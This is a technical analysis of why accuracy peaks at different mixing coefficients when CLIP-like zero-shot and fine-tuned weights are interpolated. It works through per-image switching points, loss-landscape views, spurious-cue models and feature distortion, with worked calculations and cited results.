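On ImageNet Sketch, BASIC-L's accuracy rises from 76.2% at the zero-shot end to 76.5% at α = 0.05 and 0.10, then falls to 73.6% in the middle and 68.0% at the fine-tuned end. The gain is small, about 150 of the 50,000 sketches, but the formula doesn't predict it. With Δ = −8.2 and h = 1.5, the formula puts the peak at α = −0.18, which would mean that any amount of mixing lowers accuracy.

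The formula fails here because it assumes the excess over the straight line is symmetrical. BASIC-L's excess on the sketches is 1.1 points at α = 0.10 and 0.7 points at α = 0.90, whereas the formula gives 0.5 at both. For accuracy to peak near the zero-shot end, the excess must at first rise faster than the straight line falls, which is 8.2 points over the full path. The formula's excess starts at a rate of 4h, or 6 points per full path, which is too slow. The measured excess reaches 0.7 points within the first twentieth of the path, a rate of about 14 points per full path.

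ViT-B/16 has the same lean, but it is milder. Its excess is larger at α = 0.25 than at α = 0.75 on all six test sets, clearly on ImageNet-A (8.1 points against 6.0) and slightly on ImageNet-R (5.5 against 5.3). This is probably why most of the calculated peaks in the table are a little too far from the zero-shot model. The calculated heights are also off. For ImageNet-A, the formula gives a best accuracy of 53.4%, but the measured best is 54.6%.

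A slight asymmetry in the curve moves the peak furthest when h is small, because the top of the curve is then flatter. On ImageNetV2, where BASIC-L's midpoint gain is 1.45 points, the formula predicts a peak at 0.44, but the measured peak is at 0.20 to 0.30.

### One image along the path

The formula describes the curve but doesn't explain it. Accuracy changes only when the mixed model changes its answer on an image, so an explanation has to start with how the model's answer on a single image changes as α grows.

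The simplest case is one in which the class scores are linear in the weights along the path, so that the weight-space and output-space ensembles coincide:

f(x, θ(α)) = (1 − α)·f(x, θ0) + α·f(x, θ1).

This is exact when only the linear classifier is fine-tuned and approximate when the whole network is. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) connects the approximation to the theory of lazy training, in which a network behaves almost linearly close to its starting weights.

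Under this assumption, every class score changes linearly with α, and so does the correct class's lead over each rival. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so the correct class scores higher than each rival on a single interval of α. The mixed model classifies an image correctly where all these intervals overlap. That overlap is also a single interval, which may cover the whole range of α or be empty.

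Therefore, if both models classify an image correctly, so does every mixture of the two. As the mixture moves from the zero-shot model to the fine-tuned model, its answer on a lost image, which only the zero-shot model gets right, switches from right to wrong exactly once. Its answer on a gained image, which only the fine-tuned model gets right, switches once from wrong to right.

The cross-entropy loss behaves even more simply. If s_j is the score of class j and y is the correct class, the loss on an image is

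log Σ_j exp(s_j − s_y).

When all the differences s_j − s_y are linear in α, this function is convex: between any two of its points, it never lies above the straight line joining them. An average of convex functions is also convex, so the average loss is convex for every test distribution, shifted or not. This loss can fall and then rise along the path, but once it starts to rise it cannot fall again.

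Linearity doesn't guarantee that the accuracy curve lies above the straight line between its endpoints, because accuracy only counts right answers. If every lost image switched at α = 0.2 and every gained image at α = 0.8, accuracy would drop well below the line in between, even though the loss was convex. The curve's position relative to the line depends on the values of α at which the images switch.

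### Switching points

The margin of an image is the score of its correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. A lost image has a positive margin m0 at the zero-shot end and a negative margin m1 at the fine-tuned end. If the same rival class is the strongest throughout, the margin at α is (1 − α)·m0 + α·m1, and it reaches zero at

α = m0/(m0 − m1).

If the zero-shot model has a margin of +3 and the fine-tuned model has a margin of −1, the switching point is 3/4 = 0.75. The mixed model stays right for the first three quarters of the path because the zero-shot model is right by more than the fine-tuned model is wrong. The same equation holds for a gained image. With margins of −1 and +3, the switching point is 0.25, and the mixed model is right for the last three quarters. If both margins had the same size, each image would switch at 0.5.

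The strongest rival may change as α increases. Suppose that on some lost image the zero-shot model puts the correct class 3 ahead of class A and 7 ahead of class B, while the fine-tuned model puts it 2 ahead of A and 1 behind B. The margins are again +3 and −1, but the lead over A is always positive, and the lead over B, which is 7 − 8α, stays positive until α = 0.875. In general, the margin is the smallest of several leads. Each lead is a straight line in α, and the minimum of straight lines can only bend downwards, so the margin lies on or above the straight line between m0 and m1. A change of rival can therefore make a lost image switch later than the equation predicts and a gained image switch earlier, and both help the mixture.

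### Images that neither model gets right

Mixing can also produce right answers that neither of the original models gives. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this "FalseFalseTrue" and illustrate it with the task of telling dogs, cows and camels apart. The test image is a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One model associates grass with cows and gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The other associates brown fur with camels and gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but their scores average to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which makes dog the top answer.

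If the first model is at α = 0 and the second at α = 1, the score for cow is 0.6(1 − α), which falls below 0.4 when α passes 1/3. The score for camel is 0.6α, which stays below 0.4 until α reaches 2/3. The mixture is therefore correct when α is between 1/3 and 2/3.

If scores are linear in α, an interpolated model can get an example right that both endpoint models get wrong only when there are at least three classes. With two classes, the correct class has a single rival, and its margin over that rival is linear in α, so a margin that is negative at both ends is negative everywhere in between. For the same reason, the two models must give different wrong answers. If they agree on a wrong class, that class beats the correct one at every α.

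To find out how often this happens, Lin and colleagues divided ImageNet and the five shifted sets into eight groups, according to whether the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model and the equal average of their weights were each right. Images that both models got right and the average got wrong made up about 0.5% of every dataset. Images that both got wrong and the average got right were much more common, especially in the shifted sets. If the scores had been exactly linear, the average would never have been wrong where both models were right, so the 0.5% figure suggests that linearity is a fair approximation for this network at α = 0.5. To estimate the real effect, they subtracted the 0.5% from the share of images that only the average got right, reasoning that non-linearity makes the average right on some images by accident, just as it makes it wrong on others.

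One of their findings sets a lower limit on that effect. On ImageNet-R, the average classified fewer of the images on which the two models disagree about correctness than the better single model did. Yet the average is 1.1 points more accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R as a whole. The rescued images must more than make up the difference, so after the subtraction they account for over 1.1% of the dataset. On ImageNet-A, by the same reasoning, they account for over 2.4%. (One passage of the paper names ImageNet Sketch where two others name ImageNet-A. It is probably a slip, since it would imply that the average rescued more than 5.7% of all sketches.)

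Rescued images raise accuracy along the path without changing it at either end. They add to h without changing Δ, so they move the peak towards the middle, at least if their intervals lie around the middle, as in the example with the dog. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, this moves the peak away from the zero-shot model. Rescued images help to explain why a mixture can beat the zero-shot model on these sets, but they make the early position of the peak harder to explain.

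### From images to the peak

Leaving rescued images aside, accuracy rises while gained images become correctly classified faster than lost images become misclassified, and it peaks where the two rates are equal. The peak's position therefore depends on how many images of each kind there are and when they switch.

A simple model makes this exact. Let G be the share of gained images in a test set, L the share of lost images, and B the share that both models get right. In most cases one would expect the model that is right to have the larger margin, so that lost images tend to switch late and gained images early. Suppose, then, that the switching points t of lost images have density 2t, which puts their average at 2/3, and that those of gained images have density 2(1 − t), which puts their average at 1/3. By the time the path reaches α, a fraction α² of the lost images has switched to wrong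 and a fraction 1 − (1 − α)² of the gained images has switched to right. The accuracy is

A(α) = B + L(1 − α²) + G(1 − (1 − α)²).

Its slope is 2G(1 − α) − 2Lα, which is zero at

α* = G/(G + L).

So the peak coefficient equals the number of gained images divided by the total number of gained and lost images. The peak is at 0.75 if there are three gained images for every lost one, and at 0.5 if there are equal numbers of each.

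This is the earlier formula in another form, because substituting the model's values Δ = G − L and h = (G + L)/4 into 1/2 + Δ/(8h) gives G/(G + L). The model's excess over the straight line is also exactly 4hα(1 − α). If the switching points were evenly spread, accuracy would follow the straight line and mixing would add nothing. The parabola thus corresponds to a moderate tendency for the right answer to outlast the wrong one.

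One can also run the model backwards and work out from Δ and h how many gained and lost images there should be, since G = 2h + Δ/2 and L = 2h − Δ/2. For ViT-B/16 this gives the following shares, in percent of each test set:

| Test set | Gained images | Lost images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 17.3 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| ObjectNet | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 11.4 | 24.5 |
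| ImageNet-R | 8.2 | 20.2 |

The results of Lin and colleagues allow a partial check of the model. In the model, a quarter of the lost images have switched by α = 0.5, so the mixture still gets three quarters of them right. Averaged over the five shifted sets, those three quarters make up about 12% of all images, compared with a measured 10.6%.

That is fairly close, but the model does worse on the sets where fine-tuning does the most damage. For ImageNet-R, it implies that the gained and lost images that the equal average gets right make up 21.3% of all images, compared with 20.2% for the zero-shot model. But Lin and colleagues found that the average did worse on these images than the better of the two models. The model also assumes that the whole midpoint gain comes from gained and lost images, although rescued images provide at least 1.1 of the 7.1 points on ImageNet-R and at least 2.4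 of the 8.95 on ImageNet-A. Many lost images may also switch earlier than the assumed density allows, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in the fine-tuned model. The shares in the table are therefore rough estimates, and are probably too high for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

### What α measures

Since θ(α) = θ0 + α(θ1 − θ0), one unit of α is the distance the weights moved in fine-tuning, which depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, among other things. If the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 had continued in the same direction until it was twice as far from the zero-shot model, the network now at α = 0.70 would be at 0.35, and the one at 0.40 would be at 0.20. Both peaks would be closer to α = 0, the zero-shot end, even though the best networks would be unchanged.

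If training had instead stopped at what is now α = 0.30, both accuracies would still have been rising, and both peaks would be at 1. (Real training doesn't follow a straight line, so the effect of training for longer or shorter is less tidy than this.)

Peak coefficients can therefore be compared between test sets on one path, where the unit is the same, but not between paths. The shifted average peaks at 0.60 to 0.70 for the JFT network and at 0.40 for ViT-B/16, but this doesn't show that the JFT network tolerates more fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues trained the JFT network and ALIGN with a maximum learning rate of 5·10⁻⁶, a sixth of the rate they used for CLIP, so their weights may have moved less during fine-tuning. The order of two peaks on the same path is safer to compare between paths, because stretching a path cannot reverse it.

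The scale of the class scores has a similar effect. If every score of the fine-tuned model were doubled, its answers would stay the same, but a lost image with margins of +3 and −1 would now have margins of +3 and −2. In an output-space ensemble, it would switch at α = 0.60 instead of 0.75. The accuracy at α = 0.5 would generally change too, so h reflects both how well the two models complement each other and how much weight α = 0.5 effectively gives each one.

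### Loss barriers and low-error regions

A different approach treats the loss as a landscape over all possible weights. Two good networks often lie in separate regions of low loss, with high loss between them. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Two networks have a loss barrier of height ε between them if the loss somewhere on the straight path between their weights exceeds the worse network's loss by more than ε. They have linear mode connectivity, a term from Frankle and colleagues, if the path has no significant barrier.

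Wortsman and colleagues point out that when the two ends are about equally accurate, linear mode connectivity amounts to their own observation that accuracy stays above the straight line. When the ends differ in accuracy, their observation is a stronger condition. If accuracy dropped at once from the better network's level to the worse network's and stayed there, the curve would lie far below the straight line, but it would have no barrier under a definition that compares only with the worse network.

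A lack of barriers explains why mixing does no harm, but not why it helps. To explain the benefit, Wortsman and colleagues cite a conjecture by Neyshabur and colleagues, who had fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice and found low error all along the path between the two resulting networks. The conjecture is that training may tend to stop near the edge of a low-error basin, so a point between two such networks could be closer to its centre. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports related evidence from the language model T5-base. Interpolating between two independently trained sets of weights gave better performance than either set, and a straight path reached higher performance than a curved one.

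To see what this picture implies for the position of a peak, suppose that the loss on some test distribution is a bowl:

loss(θ) = c + ½(θ − μ)ᵀH(θ − μ).

Here μ is the bottom of the bowl and H is a matrix that describes how steep it is in each direction. With d = θ1 − θ0, the lowest loss on the path is at

α = dᵀH(μ − θ0)/(dᵀHd).

Each test distribution has its own μ and H, so the lowest point along the path can differ between distributions. An early minimum on shifted data means that the bottom of the shifted-data bowl is closer to the zero-shot model than the bottom of the ImageNet bowl, with distance measured along the path and weighted by steepness.

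But this only restates the finding in terms of loss landscapes. Along a straight path through any bowl, the loss is a parabola, so the formula with Δ and h is exact for loss instead of accuracy. The basin picture explains the finding only if there is an independent reason for the two lowest points to be where they are. Wortsman and colleagues describe both the shape of the landscape and the connection between error on the two distributions as open problems. They also note that their case differs from the one behind the conjecture, because the zero-shot and fine-tuned models have seen different data.

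### When scores do not change along straight lines

For some fine-tuned CLIP models, there is a loss barrier on the straight path from the zero-shot model. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) interpolates linearly between zero-shot CLIP and several fine-tuned versions, and finds large accuracy gains on some paths and failures on others. It looks for the source of the failures in individual layers by putting the fine-tuned weights of a single layer into the otherwise unchanged zero-shot network. If each image's scores changed linearly along the path, the loss would be convex and there could be no barrier. The straight-line account of single images therefore cannot be right for the models that have one.

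The appendix by Lin and colleagues shows where linearity breaks down in a network with two layers. Suppose fine-tuning changes both. Apart from a small error, the change in the scores then has a part that is linear in the weight changes and a part that multiplies the change in one layer by the change in the other. At α, the mixed network has a fraction α of each layer's change, so it has a fraction α² of the product. If ℓ is the linear part for a given class and b is the product part, the score on the path is

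s(α) = s(0) + αℓ + α²b.

An output-space ensemble gives s(0) + α(ℓ + b) instead. The two differ by α(1 − α)b. This difference is largest at the midpoint, where the mixed weights contain a quarter of b and the averaged outputs contain half. So anything the network learned by changing both layers together appears later on the weight-space path. Because a curve with an α² term can cross zero twice, the correct class can lead at both ends and fall behind in between, which would account for the 0.5% of images that both models get right and the average gets wrong.

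The late arrival of b may partly explain why ViT-B/16 peaks at about 0.7 and 0.4 on the weight-space path but at 0.5 and 0.3 in the output-space ensemble of Zhu and colleagues. However, they averaged probabilities rather than scores, which alone could move the peaks.

The peaks can separate without non-linearity. In the four linear-classifier runs, the scores are exactly linear in α, yet average accuracy on the shifted datasets still peaks at an α at least 0.30 lower than ImageNet accuracy does. The excess can also be larger near the zero-shot end without non-linearity. For the linear classifier on ViT-B/16, the excess on ImageNet is 3.4 points at α = 0.25 and 2.7 at α = 0.75.

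### The endpoint gap and the midpoint gain

An explanation of the early peak on shifted data must account for a difference in Δ, in h, or in both. In the formula, the sign of Δ determines which side of 0.5 the peak falls on, and h limits how far from 0.5 it can be.

For ViT-B/16 fine-tuned end-to-end, h is nearly the same on ImageNet (6.9) as on the shifted average (7.05). Swapping the two values would move each calculated peak by at most 0.01. Almost all of the distance between the peaks comes from Δ, which is 13.0 on ImageNet and −4.3 on the shifted average.

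In BASIC-L the midpoint gain matters more, but it works in the opposite direction. The gain is 3.2 points on the shifted average and 1.35 on ImageNet. If it were 1.35 on both, the formula would put the shifted peak at the zero-shot end. The larger gain on shifted data moves the peak away from that end and closer to ImageNet's peak.

Δ is positive on ImageNet in all ten runs and negative on the shifted average in seven. In the other three, ALIGN fine-tuned end-to-end and both runs of the JFT network, fine-tuning raises both accuracies, so a larger h on shifted data could by itself put the shifted peak nearer the zero-shot model. For the JFT network fine-tuned end-to-end, h is larger on the shifted average (4.55) than on ImageNet (3.75), but this explains only a small part of the gap between the peaks. The calculated peak is 0.62 on the shifted average and 0.92 on ImageNet. With ImageNet's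 h, the shifted peak would move only to 0.65.

The candidate explanations concern different parts of the formula. If the fine-tuned model relies on cues that hold only in its own dataset, Δ would be lower on shifted data. If the two models make mistakes on different images, h would be higher. A difference in confidence doesn't change either endpoint accuracy, but it changes when images switch, so it can affect both h and the lean, which the formula leaves out. But in the seven runs where Δ has opposite signs, no difference in h could reverse the order of the calculated peaks, and an explanation that omits the endpoint gap would miss most of the effect.

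## Cues that hold only in the fine-tuning dataset

Training on a dataset strengthens whatever features predict its labels, including those that predict them nowhere else. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that ImageNet's training images of the class "carton" carry watermarks in Chinese characters, and that VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, uses them to recognise cartons. The watermarks should also help the network on ImageNet's held-out images, which come from the same collection, but they can't help it recognise a sketch of a carton, which has no watermark.

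If fine-tuning teaches the model many cues that hold only in ImageNet, moving towards the fine-tuned model could keep raising ImageNet accuracy after it has begun to lower accuracy on shifted data. Training on more ImageNet images would not help, since they would contain the same cues.

### A classifier with two features

A small calculation shows how far this can separate the peaks. Suppose two numbers describe each image, and the images fall into two equally common classes. The first number represents a general feature, such as an object's shape, and the second represents a dataset-specific cue. In the fine-tuning dataset, the numbers average (1, 1) for one class and (−1, −1) for the other, and each has independent normal noise with variance 1. On shifted data, the averages are (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3), so the cue still predicts the class, but more weakly.

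The classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights w, adds the results and picks a class by the sign of the sum. If μ is the average for the first class, its accuracy is

Φ(w·μ/‖w‖),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is the average score and the denominator is the size of the noise in it. Accuracy is highest when the weights are proportional to μ.

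Let the zero-shot weights be (1, 0) and the fine-tuned weights (0.6, 1.2). The mixture then has weights (1 − 0.4α, 1.2α). In-distribution, the two weights should be equal, which happens at α = 0.625. On shifted data, the second should be 0.3 times the first, which happens at α = 0.227. The accuracies, in percent, are:

| Test data | α = 0 | α = 0.227 | α = 0.625 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 84.1 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
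| Shifted | 84.1 | 85.2 | 82.1 | 76.3 |

These curves look much like the measured ones. Both peak between their endpoints, and at the in-distribution peak the mixture is less accurate on shifted data than the zero-shot model. The same is true of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

If the cue's average under shift is m, and m is between 0 and 2, shifted-data accuracy peaks at α = m/(1.2 + 0.4m). The zero-shot model does not use the cue, so its accuracy is 84.1% for every m.

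| Cue's average under shift (m) | Accuracy of the fine-tuned model | Peak coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 85.8 | 0.473 |
| 0.3 | 76.3 | 0.227 |
| 0.1 | 70.4 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 67.3 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 57.1 | 0 |

At m = 0.7, fine-tuning raises accuracy on shifted data, but that accuracy still peaks closer to the zero-shot model than in-distribution accuracy does. The JFT network and ALIGN show this pattern when fine-tuned end-to-end. The peaks can therefore separate even when a cue only becomes weaker in the shifted data.

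The peak reaches the zero-shot end only if the cue becomes useless or misleading under shift. If m is positive, the peak lies inside the path, because a small weight on the cue raises the average score in proportion to the weight but adds noise variance in proportion to the weight's square. In all ten runs of Wortsman and colleagues, the shifted average peaks inside the path. So some of the cues that fine-tuning adds must still help under shift, unless the zero-shot model has bad cues of its own that the mixture dilutes.

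The in-distribution peak comes before the end of the path for another reason, which is that the fine-tuned classifier gives the cue twice as much weight as the general feature, although the two are equally informative in the fine-tuning dataset. If both fine-tuned weights were 0.6, the in-distribution peak would be at 1 and the shifted peak at 0.417. Fine-tuning only the linear classifier gives similar results, with ImageNet accuracy peaking at 0.80 to 1.00 and average shifted accuracy at 0.35 to 0.60. Reliance on cues can therefore explain the distance between the peaks, but something else must cause in-distribution accuracy to decline before the end of the path.

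### Many cues on both sides

Real images contain many cues, and the zero-shot model also uses some of them. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) cites earlier findings that zero-shot CLIP models often associate an irrelevant attribute with a class because their training data are unbalanced. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, notes that a zero-shot model can exploit any spurious correlation that its pretraining data share with the test data.

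Lin and colleagues built a mathematical model with three classes in which both networks have such cues. Invariant features always match the class, and dataset-specific cues, which they call spurious features, always match it in the fine-tuning dataset. Under shift, each cue keeps its link to a class with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it takes the value that belongs to a class drawn at random from the three, so a larger p means a more severe shift. Each draw applies to a whole class, so the background of all dogs might become grass, which used to go with cows. Shifted accuracy is the average over such draws.

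A network that uses n_v invariant features and n_s cues gives each class one point for every feature that points to it. Consider the correct class's lead over one particular rival. Each invariant feature adds 1 to it. A cue adds 1 with probability 1 − 2p/3, subtracts 1 with probability p/3, and otherwise points to the third class and changes nothing, so on average it adds 1 − p. The average lead is (1 − p)·n_s + n_v, and its spread grows with √n_s. Lin and colleagues accordingly find a shifted accuracy of

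F_p(((1 − p)·n_s + n_v)/√n_s),

where F_p is an increasing function that depends on p.

Their example for the zero-shot and fine-tuned models has p = 0.9. The pretrained network uses 2 invariant features and 4 cues, the fine-tuned network uses 1 and 6, and they share none. The expression inside F_p is then 1.20 for the pretrained network, 0.65 for the fine-tuned one and 1.26 for their equal average, which is thus the most accurate of the three on shifted data. (The paper prints 0.97 for the fine-tuned network, but its formula gives 0.65. The order is the same.)

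Lin and colleagues consider only equal averages. The following extension to other values of α is new. It averages the two networks' outputs with weights 1 − α and α and keeps the assumption that they share no features. Write a₀ = 2 + 4(1 − p) and a₁ = 1 + 6(1 − p) for the average leads of the two networks. The expression inside F_p becomes

((1 − α)·a₀ + α·a₁)/√(4(1 − α)² + 6α²),

and it is largest at

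α = (a₁/6)/(a₀/4 + a₁/6).

The next table gives the value of the expression at both ends and at the peak. F_p changes with p, so these values are comparable only within a row.

| Shift severity p | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | At the peak | Peak coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 2.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 0.25 |

The peak moves towards the zero-shot model as the shift becomes more severe, but never reaches it. At p = 1 every cue is pure noise, yet the peak still gives the fine-tuned network a quarter of the weight because it has an invariant feature that the zero-shot network lacks. Without that feature, the peak would be at 0. It would also be at 0 if the zero-shot network used no cues, since its invariant features alone would never cause errors.

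ImageNet-A contains images selected because ImageNet-trained networks misclassify them, so cues learned from ImageNet should often point to the wrong class. In the two-feature example, that would put the peak at the zero-shot end. But ViT-B/16 peaks at 0.25 to 0.30 on ImageNet-A, which makes more sense if fine-tuning adds general knowledge along with the cues, or if mixing weakens bad cues that the zero-shot model already had.

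Invariant features that both networks use keep their full strength at every α, while the mixture averages out the cues that only one network uses. In the extension above, adding more and more shared invariant features would move the peak towards 0.40 for every p. Lin and colleagues also used shared features to explain why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs. In their model, an equal average of weights counts a shared feature four times as heavily as an unshared one, while an equal average of outputs counts it only twice as heavily. Averaging weights is therefore better if the networks mostly share invariant features and have different cues. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is a conjecture that real networks have different cues.

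Their theory has a serious limitation for the question of the two peaks. In the fine-tuning dataset, every feature points to the right class and only a little noise remains. Lin and colleagues assume that this noise is too small to matter, which makes in-distribution accuracy almost 1 for every network they consider. The curve is flat and has no peak to locate. (As p approaches 0, the formula for α approaches 0.44, but by then the shifted accuracies are all approaching 1 as well.)

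They argue that a network with more features should be more accurate in-distribution, which would favour the fine-tuned network with 7 over the pretrained one with 6. This does not seem to follow from their definitions. With n features and noise of standard deviation σ in each, the average lead is n and the noise in the lead has a standard deviation of √2·σ·n, so their ratio does not depend on n. The theory explains why accuracy on shifted data might peak near the zero-shot model, but the evidence for the late peak on ImageNet has to come from measurement.

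### Coloured patches and heat maps

Lin and colleagues used GradCAM, which marks the image regions that most influence a network's answer, to check that the two real networks use different features. In their example images, the zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models rely on different regions, and the mixture uses a wider range of them. This is weak evidence for the theory because a heat map shows where a network found its information, but not whether that information would still be valid in another dataset. A few pictures also cannot show how common the differences are. Lin and colleagues say that it is hard to determine how much a network relies on invariant or spurious features in real data.

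They therefore made a dataset in which the cues are known. MultiColorMNIST consists of handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch matches the digit perfectly. In testing, each patch takes a random colour with probability p. SingleColorMNIST is the same except that all 32 patches have one colour, so there is only one cue. On each dataset they trained two small networks from different random starting points, averaged their outputs, and repeated this 20 times. The mean accuracies, in percent, were:

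| p | Many cues: the two networks | Many cues: average | One cue: the two networks | One cue: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.8 and 96.1 | 98.1 | 54.9 and 55.0 | 54.9 |
| 0.7 | 71.1 and 71.8 | 78.6 | 37.4 and 37.6 | 37.4 |
| 0.9 | 26.0 and 26.6 | 29.3 | 19.3 and 19.5 | 19.3 |

Averaging helps only when many cues are available. Lin and colleagues also blackened one patch at a time and found that each network relied on its own subset of patches. Using 16 networks instead of one raised accuracy at p = 0.8 from 49.3% to 64.9%.

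In the single-cue results, with ten colours, a patch still has the right colour with probability 1 − 0.9p, which is 55%, 37% and 19% in the three rows. The accuracies match these numbers almost exactly, so the networks must have learned the colour and practically ignored the shape of the digit. With a perfect cue, a network can ignore the general feature almost entirely, which is more extreme than the two-feature example assumes.

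The experiment's design limits its value as evidence about CLIP. Both networks learned from the same data, which was full of these cues, whereas the zero-shot model has never trained on the fine-tuning dataset. Lin and colleagues had no suitable pretrained network for these images, so they could not average weights, and they tried only averages that counted both networks equally. The experiment supports their account of why averaging helps when networks use different cues, but it does not test whether cues move the peak towards the zero-shot model.

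### What CLIP models gain and lose

Texture may be one cue that CLIP models pick up in fine-tuning. Researchers measure its influence with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), the CLIP model ViT-L/14@336 has a shape bias of 59.8% before fine-tuning on ImageNet and 32.1% afterwards.

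This change has been seen in more than one network. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 44 fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the fine-tuned models tended to have lower shape bias. An earlier conference version, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), reports that fine-tuning on higher-resolution images improves ImageNet performance and strengthens the bias towards texture. We would expect both effects if texture is especially useful on ImageNet.

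A shift towards texture during fine-tuning is consistent with some of the peaks. ImageNetV2 has ordinary photographic textures, and its peak is in the same place as ImageNet's. ImageNet-R replaces many of those textures with paint, plastic or thread, and its peak is closer to the zero-shot model. But the hand-drawn images in ImageNet Sketch have hardly any natural texture, and fine-tuning ViT-B/16 lowers accuracy there by only 1.9 points, compared with 12.0 on ImageNet-R. The loss is 13.1 points on ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs with natural textures. A shift towards texture can't explain the order of these losses on its own. Some zero-shot CLIP models also don't favour shape. The ResNet-50 version has a shape bias of only about 21%.

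Tu and colleagues also tested their models on ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's held-out images by factors such as pose, background, pattern and size. Fine-tuned models did better than zero-shot models on images labelled for pattern or for showing only part of the object, and worse on those labelled for texture or for a larger object. Fine-tuning can therefore hurt performance even on some kinds of ImageNet image. Tu and colleagues speculate that it introduces spurious correlations, but their comparison does not identify any particular cue.

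*From What to How* (2025) makes a more direct comparison by testing models on distractors, which are images that contain something associated with a class but not the object itself. Some distractors came from an automatic search, and 50 came from a list of known dataset-specific artefacts. Zero-shot CLIP was better than linear classifiers at scoring true images above distractors. It was considerably worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with images that contain writing.

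The weakness with names may help explain why shifted accuracy rises at all along the path. A model that learns from ImageNet's labels which kind of crane each class refers to can use that knowledge on drawings of cranes too. This knowledge would play the role of the extra invariant feature in Lin and colleagues' model, alongside cues that work only on ImageNet.

Fine-tuning usually changes the training objective as well as the data, so the fact that fine-tuned models use different cues does not prove that ImageNet's images are responsible. The CLIP paper left open whether supervised training on ImageNet causes the loss of robustness. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) addressed this by training the BASIC checkpoints further with the same contrastive objective, using ImageNet class names as captions. It concluded that the labelled examples themselves might be making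 the models less robust. The sweeps by Wortsman and colleagues are consistent with this, because they also fine-tuned the BASIC models with a contrastive objective and the two accuracies still peaked at different points.

Another test is to block the cues during fine-tuning and see whether robustness improves. In *StarFT* (2025), a language model writes class descriptions that include potentially confounding features, such as a background, and a penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's output distribution over these descriptions close to the zero-shot model's. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background often indicates the type of bird, this raised accuracy by 14.30% in the worst-performing group of images and by 3.02% on average. Other robust fine-tuning methods made the results worse.

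This is some of the best evidence that cues matter, because the intervention targets them specifically. But the penalty also keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the zero-shot model, which may produce part of the benefit regardless of what the descriptions contain. A sweep over α with and without the penalty would be more informative, because if cues cause the early peak, blocking them should move the shifted-data peak towards the fine-tuned model.

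### Features that change only for familiar inputs

Fine-tuning can also damage shifted accuracy when every cue keeps its meaning. This happens in the linear model of Kumar and colleagues described earlier, where training changes features only for familiar inputs. They call this feature distortion. Their main theorem gives a minimum for the squared error L on shifted data at every moment of training:

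√L ≥ √σ_min · [(cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖)/(1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε].

Here σ_min measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, k is the number of features, and w⋆ is the ideal overall weights. θ is the angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The error in the pretrained features is at most ε, and φ measures how far the final layer is from the ideal one when training starts.

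The proof depends on φ, which measures how far the final layer starts from the ideal one. Fine-tuning leaves the features of unfamiliar inputs unchanged, so a poor final layer would have to move close to the ideal one to handle them. But the final layer and the features change together in training, so a large change in the final layer also makes the features of familiar inputs wrong. If the final layer changes less, the model still does poorly on unfamiliar inputs. If the final layer is ideal from the start, φ = 0 and the theorem does not guarantee any damage.

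Wortsman and colleagues began fine-tuning with CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which is a fairly good final layer, so the theorem has little bearing on their runs. Comparing their results with those of Kumar and colleagues suggests how much the starting final layer matters. Both teams fine-tuned ViT-B/16 end-to-end on ImageNet and reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 81.3% for Wortsman and colleagues and 81.7% for Kumar and colleagues. But Wortsman and colleagues' model was more accurate on ImageNet-R (65.6% versus 52.4%) and ImageNet-A (36.7% versus 27.8%). Their training settings differed in other respects too, so the final layer may not account for the whole difference.

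Kumar and colleagues did not study mixtures, but their mechanism has a simple consequence for the peak. In an unfamiliar direction, the features are the same at both ends of the path and therefore at every α, so the output changes linearly with the final layer. Suppose that the zero-shot model is right in unfamiliar directions and the fine-tuned model in familiar ones, that outputs change roughly linearly in familiar directions too, and that the two parts of an input are uncorrelated. Let e₀ be the zero-shot model's squared error from the familiar part and e₁ the fine-tuned model's squared error from the unfamiliar part. The mixture's error is

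(1 − α)²·e₀ + α²·e₁,

which is lowest at α = e₀/(e₀ + e₁). In-distribution there is no unfamiliar part, so e₁ = 0 and the best α is 1. The more an input differs from the training data, the closer the best α is to 0. Distortion would thus put the peaks in the observed order, and like dataset-specific cues, it would do so by lowering the fine-tuned model's accuracy on shifted data.

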